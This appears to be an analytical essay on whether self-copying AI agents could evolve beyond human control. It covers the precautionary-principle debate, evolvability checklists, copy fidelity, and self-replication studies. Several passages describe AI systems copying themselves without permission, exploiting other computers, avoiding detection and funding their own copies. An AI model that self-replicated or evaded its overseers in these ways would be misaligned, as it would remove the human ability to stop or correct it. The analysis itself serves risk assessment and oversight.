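In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) rely mainly on the precautionary principle. They quote the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that governments should prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

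They add that breeders of complex AI systems will have to judge them by their behaviour, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. If a failure occurs once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of missing it.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged animals by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but a dangerous dog can harm only a few people, while a widely copied AI system could fail in many places at once.

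Boudry's stronger objection is that the precautionary principle itself ignores the harm of doing without a technology. He blames its use against nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. The wording that Müller and colleagues quote is less vulnerable to this objection because it calls only for cost-effective measures, which also means that it does not justify every measure.

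Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would prevent few legitimate uses of AI. Complete central control over how AI systems reproduce would have much greater drawbacks, since it would presumably restrict everyone who downloads, modifies and shares models. Whether those drawbacks are acceptable depends on how likely uncontrolled evolution is, so the precautionary principle cannot settle the original dispute.

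### Thresholds for evolvability

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they have a way to measure it. They propose checking an AI system and its surroundings for five properties. Applied to two systems described earlier, the check gives these results:

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Tierra |
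|---|---|---|
| Creates new copies by itself | No, an outer program runs the process | Yes |
| Passes on changes | Yes, in the agents' code | Yes, in the programs' code |
| Has a source of variation | Yes, agents edit code | Yes, bit flips and copying accidents |
| Is under selection | Yes, through benchmark scores | Yes, through competition for memory and time |
| Can act on outside systems | No, agents work in a test environment | No, programs run on a virtual computer |

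Both systems get the same result for selection on the check, because Rana and Singh count both benchmarks and survival as forms of selection. The check therefore also needs a question about who selects.

They also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools, adapters and merges, and to release agents only if they meet certain conditions. Most of these conditions are rules rather than measurements, such as a ban on agents acquiring cloud computing by themselves. A numerical threshold could use the average number of successors each copy produces without human help, which developers could calculate from the lineage records.

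### What agents copy

When an AI agent that uses a company's model starts another agent, it copies only the harness around the model and any saved notes. The weights stay on the company's computers, so the company can stop all the copies by withdrawing the model. These agents depend on the company much as Spiegelman's RNA depended on the enzyme in the test tube. An agent with an open-weight model could copy the weights too.

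According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, a large language model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. A file of 500 gigabytes contains 4 trillion bits. The number of errors in a copy depends on the equipment, so the following table uses three assumed error rates:

| Assumed error rate | Average errors per copy | Copies with no errors |
|---|---|---|
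| 1 bit in 10¹² | 4 | 2% |
| 1 bit in 10¹⁴ | 0.04 | 96% |
| 1 bit in 10¹⁶ | 0.0004 | 99.96% |

These figures are for copying without checks. A computer can calculate a checksum for the copy, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and compare it with the original's. If the two differ, the computer copies the file again. A good 256-bit checksum would miss a random error only about once in 10⁷⁷ cases, so checked copies are almost certain to be exact.

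Even without checks, the error threshold would rarely be a problem. At the middle rate, the intact model would need an advantage of only about 4 percent over its mutants, even if every error were harmful. But most errors would do little, since a model of this size typically has hundreds of billions of weights and one wrong bit changes only one of them.

Copying preserves a model's weights almost perfectly, which leaves almost no variation for selection to act on. Spector had the same problem with programs that cloned themselves, and banned clones to keep the population evolving.

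Exact copying can also protect improvements once they arise. Harris shows that if AI systems redesign every successor, average fitness need not increase and can fall to zero. But if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a line of exact copies, fitness approaches the highest level the population can reach.

### What varies and what copies inherit

Because copying is so accurate, nearly all variation has to come from deliberate changes. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it requires training data and much more computation than copying a file. Changing the text or code around the model takes fewer resources. An agent can rewrite its instructions, add to its notes or write a new tool while it works. Rana and Singh cite an experiment called Continual Harness, in which an agent improved its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run.

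Such changes become hereditary only if the agent passes them to its copy. An agent's offspring inherits the original weights but nothing the parent learned, unless the agent also copies its notes.

An agent may summarise or rewrite its notes for its offspring, so the notes may not be copied accurately. If the notes contain 20 useful instructions and each has a 97 percent chance of surviving a rewrite, only 54 percent of the offspring receive all 20. By the simple formula for the error threshold, selection can preserve the full set only if agents that have it reproduce at least 1.84 times as fast as the rest. The threshold could therefore matter for rewritten notes, even though it hardly matters for weights. An agent can avoid the problem by copying the notes word for word and adding new ones.

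The same distinction between inherited and lost changes helps to judge the claim in Open Forum's article that AI already meets the conditions for evolution. The article correctly notes that people copy models, models vary, and people are more likely to reuse the ones that perform well. But cars meet the same conditions, because factories copy them, designs differ, and successful designs influence later ones.

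*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes current language models as "persistence without descent". A company trains and updates a model, and the improvements accumulate, but the model does not reproduce independently. This description fits large commercial models well but open-weight models less well, because open-weight models have many modified descendants. People still make nearly all of those descendants.

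### Who pays and who selects

Every copy of an agent needs a computer and electricity. Ray's Tierra system gave each program processor time automatically, so a program only had to copy itself to keep its lineage going. An AI agent's copies normally run because a person or company pays for them. Harris treats this as the main source of human control, because people can decide whether to run the successors an AI system designs even if they can't predict what those successors will be.

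Agents could loosen this control by earning money or by using computers without permission. If an agent sold translations and used the income to run more copies of itself, its customers would affect which variants spread, perhaps without knowing that the agents were reproducing. Their choices would also favour agents that spend more of their income on copies, although the customers were only choosing a cheap translation. Boudry could call these customers unintentional breeders, but the arrangement would be closer to an ecosystem than to breeding, especially if no owner could stop the spending.

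An agent that copied itself without permission would depend even less on what people wanted, because it would survive by finding computers and avoiding detection. Cybersecurity experts told Live Science that this is difficult for large models, because copying one takes a lot of computing power and creates noticeable network traffic.

That obstacle is smaller for small models. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on Anthropic's website in October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves onto cheap household devices. They added that stronger models can already complete the whole process in simplified tests. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues had found that five leading models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

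### Copies and lineages

An agent that can copy itself once may still fail to found a lasting lineage. If each agent leaves 0.8 successors on average, a founder and all its descendants add up to an average of only five agents before the lineage dies out. There may still be many copies at any time if people or other agents keep producing new founders, so the number of copies does not show whether any lineage can sustain itself.

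Even a lineage that lasts may not evolve. If every copy has the same weights and instructions, some leave more successors than others only because of luck or the computers they run on. Cadotte (2026) writes in *Evolutionary AI Control* that evidence of autonomous evolution would have to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants.

Evidence that AI systems can copy themselves is far from enough to show that they could evolve without a human breeder. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability "is not yet a consequence of evolution", but argue that it makes a transition to an ecosystem possible. The systems acquired the ability through training, and selection would need many generations of copying outside human control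 to shape it.

Neither side of the *PNAS* exchange cites a documented lineage of AI agents that has kept reproducing, varying and undergoing selection without human control. Such a lineage could exist unrecognised, because detecting it would require knowing which copy came from which and what had changed in between. The lineage records that Rana and Singh propose would provide this information only for copies that developers know about.
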